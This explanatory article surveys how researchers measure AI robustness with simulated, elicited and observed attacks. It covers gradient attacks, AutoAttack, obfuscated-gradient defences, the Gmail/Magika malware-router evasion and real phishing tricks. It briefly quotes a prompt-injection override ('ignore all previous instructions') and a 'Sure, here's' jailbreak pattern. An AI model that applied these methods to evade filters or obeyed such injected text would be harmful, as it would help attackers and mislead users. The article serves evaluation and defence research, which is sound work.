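# Simulated and Real-World Attacks as Data for Measuring the Robustness of AI Systems

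## Three sources of attack data and what each one measures

Adversarial robustness is the ability of an AI system to keep giving correct results when someone feeds it inputs chosen to make it fail. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), dates the first demonstrations of such attacks on spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to make such inputs for neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI.

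To measure robustness, researchers need attacks. They can write an algorithm that produces them, they can ask or pay people to try, or they can collect what spammers, fraudsters and trolls have already produced for their own ends. Results from these sources often disagree about the same system, sometimes by a wide margin, and much of the disagreement arises because the figures measure different things under similar names. (Tampering with a model's training data is a separate subject. Everything below concerns inputs to a finished model.)

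### What an attack looks like

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam and not spam. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from film reviews. A classifier rated the sentence "the acting is amateurish" as negative, with 64% confidence. An attack algorithm then changed one letter, turning "amateurish" into "amateirish", and the classifier rated the new sentence as positive, with 82% confidence. The altered sentence is an *attack instance*, a single input that someone made or altered to cause a model to fail. The *target model* is the model it was meant to fool, here the review classifier.

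Another algorithm replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic". The classifier again switched to positive, but any reader would too, so the switch is not evidence of a weakness. Researchers therefore look for *label preservation*, the condition that an altered input means the same thing to a human reader as the original.

An attack on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, tries to control what the model writes or does. In *prompt injection*, the attacker places instructions in content that the model will read, hoping they will replace the user's task. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) found that the most common wording on web pages tells the model to ignore all previous instructions and return some random numbers. If a user asks for a summary of such a page and gets numbers, the attack has worked. In a *jailbreak*, the user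 is the attacker and uses a prompt to try to make the model do what its developer trained it to refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) mentions a very simple form, in which the user makes a forbidden request and adds that the answer should begin with "Sure, here's".

Scoring such attempts first requires a *threat model*, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources they have. A spammer, for instance, wants a message delivered, sees only whether it arrived, can reword it as long as it still makes the offer, and will eventually give up. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is usually either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker with no limits could alter the model itself.

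### Who made the attack, and for which system

A *simulated attack* is one that researchers produce by running an algorithm or pipeline against a model they chose. An *elicited attack* comes from a person who was invited or paid to attack, as in a competition or a red-teaming exercise (an organised search for a system's flaws). An *observed attack* is one that somebody made for their own purposes and researchers collected afterwards.

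These terms describe only an attack's maker. Discussions of attack data often confuse this with whether the attack was aimed at the system now under test. A *fresh attack* is an attack on the system under test. A *stored attack set* is a fixed collection of attack instances, from any source, that researchers reuse on systems other than the original target. *Transfer* occurs when an instance succeeds against a model other than the one it was made for.

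The most demanding kind of fresh attack is the *adaptive attack*, whose maker knows the defence and changes the attack in response to it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, with the attacker restricted only by the threat model. Running a standard attack program with default settings against a new defence also produces a fresh attack, but not an adaptive one. Carlini and colleagues point out that such a program may fail against the new defence only because earlier researchers tuned it against earlier ones.

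Each of the three sources supplies both fresh and stored attacks in practice. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran a search algorithm against image classifiers they had trained, and also published a challenge inviting others to attack the same networks. TCAB is a stored set of algorithmic attacks on text classifiers. Dynabench, a framework for testing language systems, uses examples that human adversaries wrote. The face-recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts by real attackers to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, which Vassilev and colleagues cite as evasion outside the laboratory.

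| Who made the attack | Fresh: aimed at the system under test | Stored: made earlier, for another system |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm (simulated) | The search that Mądry and colleagues ran against their own image classifiers | TCAB, from Asthana and colleagues |
| An invited person (elicited) | Entries to the public challenge of Mądry and colleagues | Examples that people wrote for Dynabench, reused on a later model |
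| A real attacker (observed) | Masks, deepfakes and borrowed photographs shown to ID.me | Injections from web pages, which Khodayari and colleagues replayed against 13 models |

Using fresh attacks can by itself change a result considerably. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the best network from Mądry and colleagues was more than 89% accurate against the strongest fresh attacks they tried and more than 95% accurate against weaker transfer attacks. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the figures were 46% and more than 64%.

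Stored attacks can also lose their effect over time. In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2023) retested four altered comments that earlier researchers had used against Perspective API, a service that scores text for toxicity. Spelling "idiot" as "idiiot" had once cut a comment's score from 0.84 to 0.20. By 2022 the service had gone through new versions, and it gave the same misspelt comment 0.88. The other three scores had also risen, to between 0.55 and 0.86. Four comments are a very small sample, and their higher scores don't show how the newer version would handle a new attack.

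Some datasets combine features of more than one row of the table. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) gathered over 600,000 disguised spellings that people had written online and built an algorithm that attacks classifiers with them. Ye and colleagues used the same method to find spellings. They took comments from an existing dataset, used a classifier to identify the word that mattered most in each, and replaced it with a disguised version. The spellings are real, but nobody posted the resulting sentences, so under the definitions above these are simulated attacks built from observed material.

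### Three quantities

Let $f$ be the model, $x$ an input and $y$ its correct label. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate.

Simulated attacks usually serve to estimate a worst case:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{x'\in S(x)}L(f(x'),y)\right]$$

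Here $D$ is the distribution of ordinary inputs and $S(x)$ is the set of altered versions of $x$ that the threat model allows, for example all images in which each pixel differs from the original by at most a small amount. The formula takes the worst loss over the allowed changes to each input and averages it over inputs. With the 0-or-1 loss, one minus this average is the *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attacker has tried to change each one.

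A few hundred or a few thousand samples are often enough to estimate an ordinary average, but the maximum is harder to find, and Carlini and colleagues note that it usually can't be computed exactly. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. Attack algorithms instead search for inputs that make the system fail. Projected gradient descent, which Mądry and colleagues used, starts at a random point in the allowed set, calculates which small change to each pixel would raise the loss, takes a step in that direction, moves back into the allowed set if the step led outside it, and repeats until the loss levels off. Since any search can miss the worst input, the robust accuracy that researchers report is an upper bound on the true figure, provided that the altered inputs have kept their labels.

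Researchers who run several attack algorithms must also decide how to combine the results. *Position* (2024) gives separate formulas for the average and the worst case over attacks, and the two can differ widely. If two algorithms fool a classifier on opposite halves of the inputs, the average failure rate is 50%, but an attacker who can pick the better algorithm for each input always succeeds.

Observed attacks lead to a different expression:

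$$R_{\text{obs}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim A}\left[L(f(x),y)\right]$$

$A$ is the distribution of inputs that real attackers send, so this is the average loss over those inputs. It has no maximum because the attackers have already chosen their inputs, which may not be the most damaging ones. The average is easy to compute, but a representative sample is hard to get. ID.me's 80,000 attempts include only those that the service detected. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. That sample excluded any phishing pages that the detector had confidently passed. $A$ also changes over time, partly in response to the defence.

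The worst case is an upper limit on what real attackers can achieve only if they start from the same kind of inputs and stay inside $S(x)$, and many do neither. One man whom US prosecutors accused of unemployment fraud got fake driver's licences past ID.me by using wigs, which fall outside $S(x)$ when it allows only small changes to each pixel. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) examined deployed systems to which they had full access. They found such unsophisticated attacks more probable than pixel-level ones and just as hard to defend against.

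For a stored attack set of $n$ instances the quantity is a plain count:

$$R_{\text{stored}}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i)\neq y_i\right]$$

The failure rate on a stored set of attacks is the number of instances on which the model fails, divided by the number of instances in the set. It takes little effort to measure, and every laboratory that uses the set runs the same test. But the attacker's capabilities stay fixed whatever the defender does, which Evtimov and colleagues call a static threat model.

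A language model's response often has no correct label to compare against, so researchers report an *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts that make the system fail under a stated rule for what counts as failure. The rate depends on that rule as well as on the attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a paper that reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for another on the same model. The 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each harmful request, and the 31% from a single response. A request with a 1% chance of succeeding on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the two figures could differ widely even if neither method were better than the other. The judge, the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a failure, is another source of error. In an example from Chouldechova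 and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of each one's responses, but the expected success rates are 46% and 60% because the judge errs in different directions on the two.

### One filter, four correct numbers

In this hypothetical example with invented figures, staff at a social platform test its filter for abusive posts on 1,000 abusive posts in plain spelling. The filter catches 950, or 95%.

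They then run a simulated attack. Under the threat model, the algorithm can change up to three characters in a post and query the filter 500 times. It attacks the 950 posts that the filter caught and finds a version that gets through for 760 of them. The filter still catches 190 of the original 1,000 posts, so its robust accuracy is 19%. The attack success rate is 760 out of 950, or 80%. The two percentages do not add up to 100 because the 50 posts that the filter initially missed count against robust accuracy but are left out of the attack success rate.

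Next, moderators read a random sample of users' posts, including those the filter let through, until they have found 1,000 abusive posts that users had disguised. The filter catches 850 of these, or 85%. Finally, the staff download 1,000 attacks that an algorithm had generated against another company's model, and the filter catches 600, or 60%.

A manager who wants to know how much abuse reaches readers this month needs the 95% and the 85%. If one abusive post in ten is disguised, the filter catches 94% of the total (nine tenths of 95 plus one tenth of 85). The 19% measures how the filter would perform if someone ran a search of this kind against it, with the same limits of 500 queries and three characters, so it doesn't enter the sum unless someone is doing that. A larger budget or a better algorithm could lower it. The 19% could also be too low already. If moderators found that 190 of the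 760 altered posts no longer read as abuse, only 570 successful attacks would remain and robust accuracy would be 38%.

The 60% score measures how well the filter handles transferred attacks, which were found by searching for changes that fool a different model. That is a plausible reason why the filter does better on these 1,000 posts than on attacks made for it. It does worse on them than on users' own disguises, which suggests only that the stored changes are harder for this filter than what users currently try. The score is useful for comparing this filter with a rival on the same posts, but it can mislead if the set keeps only attacks that worked, as TCAB does. In that case the original target model scores 0% by construction, and a filter that scores 60% may be no more robust than that model.

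## The case for simulating the strongest attacker

Defenders cannot choose who attacks them. A system that withstands unskilled attackers this month may face a more skilled one next month, and the earlier test will not have shown whether it can withstand them. Supporters of worst-case testing therefore fix a threat model and judge a system by the strongest attack within it. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because researchers would have to show that no permitted attack gets past a defence to prove that it works, while a single successful attack refutes the claim. They ask people who have built a defence to try as hard as possible to break it.

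On this view the imagined attacker also knows how the defence works. Security engineers call this assumption Kerckhoffs's principle, which dates from 1883. Cryptographers, for example, publish their algorithms and keep only the keys secret. Carlini and colleagues also let the defender of an AI system keep a secret, if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. In a *white-box* test the attacker has full access to the model. A system that survives such a test should also survive attackers who know less, because an attacker with full access can do anything they can. In a *black-box* test the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, so passing it is little evidence that the system would withstand attackers with more access.

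Simulating the strongest attacker is useful even if no one wants to attack. Carlini and colleagues doubt that real adversaries have much financial motive to make self-driving cars misread road signs. But if a determined adversary can't make a car's vision system fail, that is strong evidence that random conditions on the road won't either.

### How a gradient attack works

A CIFAR10 photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The usual threat model lets the attacker change each number by at most 8, which a viewer hardly notices. Even if the attacker could only raise or lower each number by exactly 8, there would be $2^{3072}$ versions of the picture, far too many to try.

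To search among them, the attacker needs a measure of how close the classifier is to a mistake. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer. For a picture of a dog, the loss is about 0.11 if the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives "dog" a probability of 0.1.

The gradient of this loss is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value, showing how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. During training, developers compute gradients to find out how to adjust the network's weights. An attacker who has the weights can run the same calculation on the picture and get all 3,072 numbers from one backward pass through the network.

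Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, set out projected gradient descent, the search that Mądry and colleagues used, as a rule for each step. For a pixel limit it is:

$$x_{i+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\left(x_i+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x_i}L(x_i,y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the picture after $i$ steps, $y$ is the correct label, $\nabla_{x_i}L$ is the gradient and $\alpha$ is the step size. The sign function keeps only whether each number in the gradient is positive or negative, so every colour value moves up or down by the same amount. The projection $\mathrm{Proj}$ moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed value.

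Suppose one colour value in the original picture is 100, so the attacker may use anything from 92 to 108. The attack starts at a random permitted value, say 103, with a step size of 2. If the gradient for this value stays positive, the first two steps give 105 and 107. A third would give 109, which the projection sets back to 108. The other 3,071 values change at the same time. The attacker stops when the classifier gives a wrong answer or the steps run out.

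An attacker without the model's weights cannot compute the gradient with a backward pass. They could estimate it by changing one colour value at a time and watching the classifier's scores, but a single step would take at least 3,072 queries. Square Attack, a black-box method, uses random search instead. It makes a random change to the picture, queries the classifier, and keeps the change only if the scores have moved towards a wrong answer. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, gave it 5,000 queries per picture. On the CIFAR10 network from Mądry and colleagues, it reduced accuracy to 53.10%, while the best gradient attack reduced it to 44.28%. On the same group's network for handwritten digits, Square Attack was stronger, reducing accuracy to 88.56%, compared with 90.57% for the best gradient attack.

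### How adaptive attacks became the standard

A gradient attack can fail because the network is robust or because the gradient is useless, and the researcher sees the same high accuracy either way. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that researchers had often confused the two. They examined nine defences meant to withstand white-box attacks, all accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design left an attacker without a usable gradient even though inputs that fooled the network still existed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner circumvented six of these completely and one partly, in each case under the threat model its designers had chosen.

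One of the seven, thermometer encoding, turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-step scale, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the real encoding to compute the network's output, but calculated the gradient as if the encoding were a smooth function. The gradients were slightly wrong, but following them still led to pictures that fooled the network. The defence's designers had reported 80% robust accuracy for their best version, and the new attack cut it to 30%.

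Another team's defense was to resize and pad each picture at random before classifying it. The team had dismissed an attack that accounted for many random choices at once as computationally impossible. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner averaged the gradient over random resizings, and the classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 32.8% to zero.

Both defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients used *adversarial training*, in which developers attack a network during training and teach it the right answers for the altered inputs. One was the method of Mądry and colleagues.

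After this, more researchers tested their new defences with adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share who did so rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then took thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and circumvented every one, although almost all had come with an adaptive test. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence and had not adapted it to their own. The result shows that a designer's own adaptive test can be too weak, but it doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general, because Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas. The same pattern appeared again in 2025 with defences for language models.

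### A standard test and its limits

If every defence needs its own attack, two laboratories can't easily compare results. Croce and Hein addressed this with AutoAttack, a package of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their step size automatically. A third searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth is Square Attack. The network fails on an image if any of the four attacks makes it misclassify that image.

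The two gradient versions differ in their loss, and the first uses cross-entropy. When a network is extremely confident, the probability of the correct answer rounds to 1 and the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, so the attack stalls. The second version uses a loss that depends on the relative sizes of the network's scores, and it keeps working. On one CIFAR10 network, accuracy was 79.67% under the first version and 41.16% under the second.

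Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it to be the strongest possible attack.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, adopted AutoAttack as its standard evaluation. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) fixed the limit on pixel changes for each image dataset. They excluded networks with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop that runs during classification, because standard attacks tend to overestimate the robustness of such networks. They also invited outsiders to submit stronger attacks, and the leaderboard shows both the AutoAttack accuracy and the lowest accuracy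 anyone has found.

A network's reported robust accuracy can be far higher than its accuracy under a stronger attack. One network keeps only the largest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so small changes to a picture make its output change abruptly. Its designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and more restarts of two of its component attacks reduced it to 7.40%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced a related network's robust accuracy to 0.16% with an attack designed for this defence.

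Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) is partial evidence against this. It describes a program that assembles an attack for each defence from reusable parts. On 10 of 24 defences, the program found between 3.0% and 50.8% more successful inputs than AutoAttack, and on the rest it was about as strong or stronger. But such a program can only combine parts that researchers have given it.

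As of April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at the limit of 8, compared with 66.56% for the best entry from 2021 and 44.04% for the network from Mądry and colleagues. The newest entries dated from 2024. The second-placed network scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to its design reduced its score to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 categories, the best result was 42.66%.

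The benchmark is far from solved, and progress on it seems to have slowed, but researchers still use its tools, such as AutoAttack, with which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) measures robustness. Robust networks also make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the CIFAR10 networks on this leaderboard with conventionally trained networks of the same or a related design. The robust ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures. More than half of the comparisons used a related design, but the gap was similar, at 7.9 points, for exact matches.

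### A weakness in Gmail's malware filter

The networks on RobustBench are research models, and few people have a reason to attack them. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, applied the same kind of search to a system in daily use. Gmail checks attachments for malware in stages. A quick scan looks for known signatures, then a router identifies the file's type and sends it to a scanner that specialises in that type. The router relies partly on Magika, a neural network that reads 512 bytes from each of the beginning, middle and end of a file. An attacker who makes Magika mistake a PDF for another file type can get it sent to a scanner that isn't designed to find malware in PDFs.

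Google had published Magika, and Gmail was running the same weights at the time, so attackers had white-box access to the deployed model. Nasr and colleagues used gradients to choose which bytes to change. With five changed bytes, Magika misidentified 90% of files, but some changes would have made a file unusable. They then restricted the search to bytes that can change without breaking the file, such as comments in a PDF. In seven common formats, changing 13 of these bytes was enough for a 90% success rate, and with no limit on the number of bytes, the attack always worked.

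These rates count only Magika's errors. To test the whole of Gmail, the researchers altered one malicious PDF and sent it to a second account of theirs, and Gmail delivered it. They also had to remove ".pdf" from the file name, because Gmail otherwise appeared to send the file straight to the PDF scanner. A recipient may be less willing or able to open a file without that ending. The experiment showed that malware could get through Gmail this way, but it didn't estimate how much could have.

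Nasr and colleagues first tried simpler repairs. Retraining Magika and keeping the new weights secret cut the attack's success rate with 10 changed bytes from 90% to 35%, but an attacker could regain most of the lost success by training several imitations of the model and finding changes that fooled them all. They settled on scrambling the input with one round of AES, a standard encryption method, under a secret key before it reaches the network. An attacker who trained 512 imitations with other keys then had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google put this version into Gmail.

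The repair follows Kerckhoffs's principle by making the method public and keeping the key secret. It protects against attacks that people develop on the open version and transfer to Gmail. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that someone who has access to the deployed model, or who can make a very large number of queries, could still beat the repair. Replacing a leaked key would presumably require training a new network, which takes longer than changing a password.

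Nasr and colleagues concede that there are very few known cases of real adversaries using gradients to harm a production system, a point that critics of simulation press much further. The usual explanation is that easier methods exist. Someone who wants to fool an image classifier can try pictures until one works, or adjust the contrast. Nasr and colleagues argue that Gmail was different, because an attacker who didn't change a few bytes would have had to do the laborious work of hiding a program's behaviour from a specialised scanner. They do not report that any criminal had changed bytes in this way. Supporters of simulation can count it in their favour that the repair came before any known attack, but the case can't show whether an attack would have come.

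### When surviving the strongest attack is enough

The repair of Gmail rests on a direct finding of failure. Reassurance from a good test result needs a further step. Let $T(x)$ be the set of versions of an input $x$ that real attackers would make. If the allowed set $S(x)$ contains all of $T(x)$, then

$$\max_{x'\in T(x)}L(f(x'),y)\;\le\;\max_{x'\in S(x)}L(f(x'),y)$$

and a classifier that is right on everything in $S(x)$ is also right on everything a real attacker would send. If some member of $T(x)$ lies outside $S(x)$, the test leaves open what the classifier will do with it.

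Suppose that a website screens uploads with a classifier that withstands every change of up to 8 per colour value. A user whose picture is blocked brightens the whole picture by 20 and tries again. Nearly every value has now changed by more than the limit, although anyone would still recognise the picture. Mirroring the picture takes one click and can change many values by 100 or more. The website's staff cannot tell from the classifier's robust accuracy at a limit of 8 how it will treat either version.

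A word-swap limit has similar gaps. Suppose the threat model for a comment filter lets an attacker replace up to two words with dictionary synonyms. Given the invented comment "You are an idiot and nobody wants you here", the algorithm might replace "idiot" with "fool". A user might instead write "idi0t", put spaces between the letters, or add a friendly sentence at the end, none of which the limit allows. The spellings that Le and colleagues collected show that people do disguise words in this way.

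Nasr and colleagues showed that adversarial training can stop protecting a model abruptly when attacks exceed the size used in training. They trained copies of Magika against changes of up to 5, 10 or 15 bytes. The copies resisted attacks within those limits, but the success rate approached 100% once the attacker changed more bytes. Small limits make sense for pictures because a person has to recognise the result, but a real attacker does not have to stop at 15 bytes, since a malicious file with 1,000 altered bytes is just as harmful if it still runs. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) likewise concludes that adversarial training has held up in tests, but that its protection does not carry over from one threat model to another.

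Supporters of worst-case testing acknowledge this. Carlini and colleagues write that robustness to small pixel changes does not imply robustness to more realistic threats, and Croce and colleagues call such robustness necessary but not sufficient. Supporters defend the small set because it is precise enough for a fair test, and because a system that fails inside it will, in the words of Carlini and colleagues, "almost certainly" fail under a more realistic threat model too. That argument is good where real attackers can make the small changes, as they can with files, but weaker where an attacker holds a printed photograph up to a camera and cannot control single pixels. In that case, $S(x)$ excludes some changes the attacker can make and includes others the attacker cannot.

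The natural reply is to widen the set of allowed attacks. If users brighten and mirror pictures, the threat model should include those changes and the search should cover them. Researchers have already built threat models around rotations, shifts and colour changes. For malware, the set could include every file that still does the same harm, so it would contain every real attack by definition.

But a wider set is harder to search. A program can quickly check a handful of brightness levels, while the number of files that do the same harm is almost unlimited, and many of the edits that turn one into another have no gradient to guide the search. A failed search of such a set is weak evidence that it contains no successful attack. The tester therefore has to choose between a small set that a program can search well and a large one that contains what attackers do. Testers also have more trouble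 guaranteeing that a change preserves the correct label, because the limit of 8 is small enough to keep a dog looking like a dog and looser rules may not be. Adversarial training on the wider set can also reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. Magika was 99% accurate on unaltered files without such training, 97% after training against 10-byte changes, and below 90% after training against 15-byte changes.

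Widening a threat model also requires someone to know what to add. The website's staff can add mirrored pictures once they have thought of them or found them in users' uploads.

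## The case for studying what attackers do

A second group of researchers would start with those uploads. In their view, people who attack AI systems want money, access or an audience, and fooling a model is at most a step toward getting it. Attackers therefore take the easiest route they can find, and the model is only one part of the system they face. Defenders have limited budgets too, so they should find out what attackers do and prepare for the most likely attacks first.

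### The stop sign that fell over

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found that well over fifty recent papers on defences used the same rules. The attacker received a randomly chosen input and could change it only within a small numerical limit, such as 8 per colour value. Many of these papers cited security as their motivation, so Gilmer and his colleagues looked for a real attacker who would have to follow such rules.

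A common example was an attacker who alters a stop sign so slightly that people don't notice, but a self-driving car fails to stop. Making such a sign takes skill, and it may not fool the model in the car. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the attacker could instead knock the sign over, which takes no skill and works in any light and from any angle. Wind sometimes knocks signs over too, so the car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway.

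They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit, and looked for an example of each kind.

| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that nobody can see | None that they found convincing |
| A given input, with any changes that keep its content | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match, cropped or filmed from a television |
| Any input that seems genuine to people nearby | A disguise that gets a banned person past both cameras and guards |
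| Any input that delivers a certain content | Spam that carries an advertisement, or malware that still runs |
| Any input at all | Something that unlocks a stolen phone by fooling its face recognition |

Staying unnoticed can help an attacker, but an attacker who can't do so may still succeed with a cruder attack. For example, someone streaming a pirated boxing match might crop the picture to try to evade copyright detection, since viewers will put up with the cropping.

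A small experiment showed how little protection carries over from the first row to the second. The handwritten-digit network from Mądry and colleagues held up well against small changes. Gilmer and colleagues left the digit alone and changed the background pixels as much as they liked, which reduced the network's accuracy to zero. They also drew a line across the picture at a random angle, and the network made a mistake after a median of six tries.

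Attackers who can choose their own input may not need to modify it. If a filter wrongly passes 5% of banned pictures, someone with a large collection of them needs 20 tries on average to get one through. If adversarial training raised that error rate by 7.6 percentage points, the average gap for the CIFAR10 networks described earlier, the rate would be 12.6% and the average would fall to about eight tries. Gilmer and colleagues call this the *test set attack*, and every defence they reviewed was open to it.

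Ian Goodfellow, one of the five co-authors, disagreed with part of this in the paper. He argued that the number of errors often matters less for security than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. Gradient attacks find errors of that kind. He wanted developers to weigh ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack according to how often they expect to face an attacker.

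### One model among many parts

Evtimov and colleagues reached a similar view in their 2020 study of deployed systems. In a 2021 conference talk, *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Anderson counted more than 2,300 papers on machine learning security published in six years. He also cited a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their models. At a research seminar the following year, participants from industry repeatedly said that "real attackers guess". Anderson and five others, most of them also from industry, took up the point.

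*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a machine-learning model from a machine-learning system. The model turns an input into an output, such as a score. The system also includes the programs that prepare the input, fixed rules, other models, and whatever decides what to do with the score. An attacker can defeat the system without fooling the model. In one attack the paper describes, a picture turns into a different picture when the system shrinks it to the size the model expects, and the model correctly labels the new picture instead of the original.

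Their main example is the spam defence at Facebook, whose parent company employed one of them. If a spammer tries to post a pornographic picture with a link, the first of four layers looks for signs that a program is posting it. The second checks whether the account is fake or stolen. The third looks at behaviour, such as how fast the account acts and how it connects with other users. Only the fourth examines the content, where Facebook gets the most use from the deep-learning classifiers that researchers usually attack.

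A simulated attack that needs hundreds of quick queries would probably fail at the first layer. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer caught them. Facebook's response also varies. It may delete the post, ban the account, ask for proof that the user is human, or wait. Apruzzese and colleagues call such a system *invisible* because outsiders may not know whether, when or why it reacted. Square Attack, for example, would have no scores to work with.

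They conclude that an attacker must get past every layer to succeed, but they give no figures for how much spam each layer stops. Extra parts can also create weaknesses. In Gmail, for example, a mistake by the file-type router was enough to send malware to the wrong scanner. Testing the whole system can therefore raise or lower the estimate of risk.

### A month of phishing pages

Apruzzese and colleagues then looked for real attacks like those in research papers. In August 2022 they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In the slides for their conference talk, they report finding no evidence of a real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or involved gradients.

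They then asked a security company about its phishing detector. The detector uses several image classifiers to check a page's logo, general appearance and login form, and combines their outputs into a score. When the score is uncertain, a human analyst looks at the page. The researchers limited their search to the 40 sites that phishers imitated most. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain.

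Two of the researchers went through the screenshots and set aside each page that might be a deliberate attempt to fool the detector. They had decided to stop at 100 such pages and reached that number after looking at 4,600. Vassilev and colleagues quote both figures. The other 4,500 pages differed from anything in the detector's training data for ordinary reasons, such as a company's new logo.

The 100 pages contained simple tricks, sometimes several on one page. Phishers altered the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and used cropping on 20. They left out the name on 16 pages, left out the logo on 13 and stretched the logo on 11. They disguised the login wording on six pages, with spellings such as "Passwrd". Many of these tricks keep software from reading the text in an image, an approach phishers have used for decades. Skilled people can also fool detectors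 without gradients. The winners of a 2021 phishing competition beat seven detectors using their knowledge of web pages.

The counts show that low-effort tricks still caused problems for a commercial detector in 2022. They don't measure how often each trick worked, because a page with an uncertain score goes to an analyst instead of being let through.

Phishers continued to use simple tricks after that. According to the OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, researchers at the security company Barracuda found more than a million phishing emails padded with hidden harmless text. The emails had bypassed both traditional and AI-based filters. Language models made this old trick easier by letting the senders produce the emails in bulk. Barracuda sells protection against such emails, and the success rate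 can't be calculated from its count without knowing how many emails the filters stopped.

### What researchers study and what companies worry about

Academic researchers rarely studied such attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences published between 2019 and 2021, and found 88, or about 6%, on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Of these, 78 covered only deep learning. Almost two thirds used images, while 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, where attackers are active every day. One in five included an experiment on a real system.

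Costs received even less attention. Of the 88 papers, 27% did not mention economics. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's working time. Apruzzese and colleagues stress that they are criticizing what the field as a whole overlooks, not any single paper.

Many companies see no reason to act. In a 2022 survey, researchers asked hundreds of practitioners about countermeasures, and Apruzzese and colleagues sum up the general response as "Why do so?" They also quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part of such a crime is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving an obvious mark on them, rather than optimising an input. Since plenty of more common attacks already got past detection, he saw no reason to prioritise this one.

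In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed practitioners to compare researchers' threat models with how companies use AI. They started from the complaints that researchers often study a model in isolation, although companies run it as part of a longer chain of programs, and that academic attacks often change inputs in impractical ways. A survey can test the first complaint well because practitioners know their own systems, but their answers are less reliable on the second because many of them have never looked for attacks on their models.

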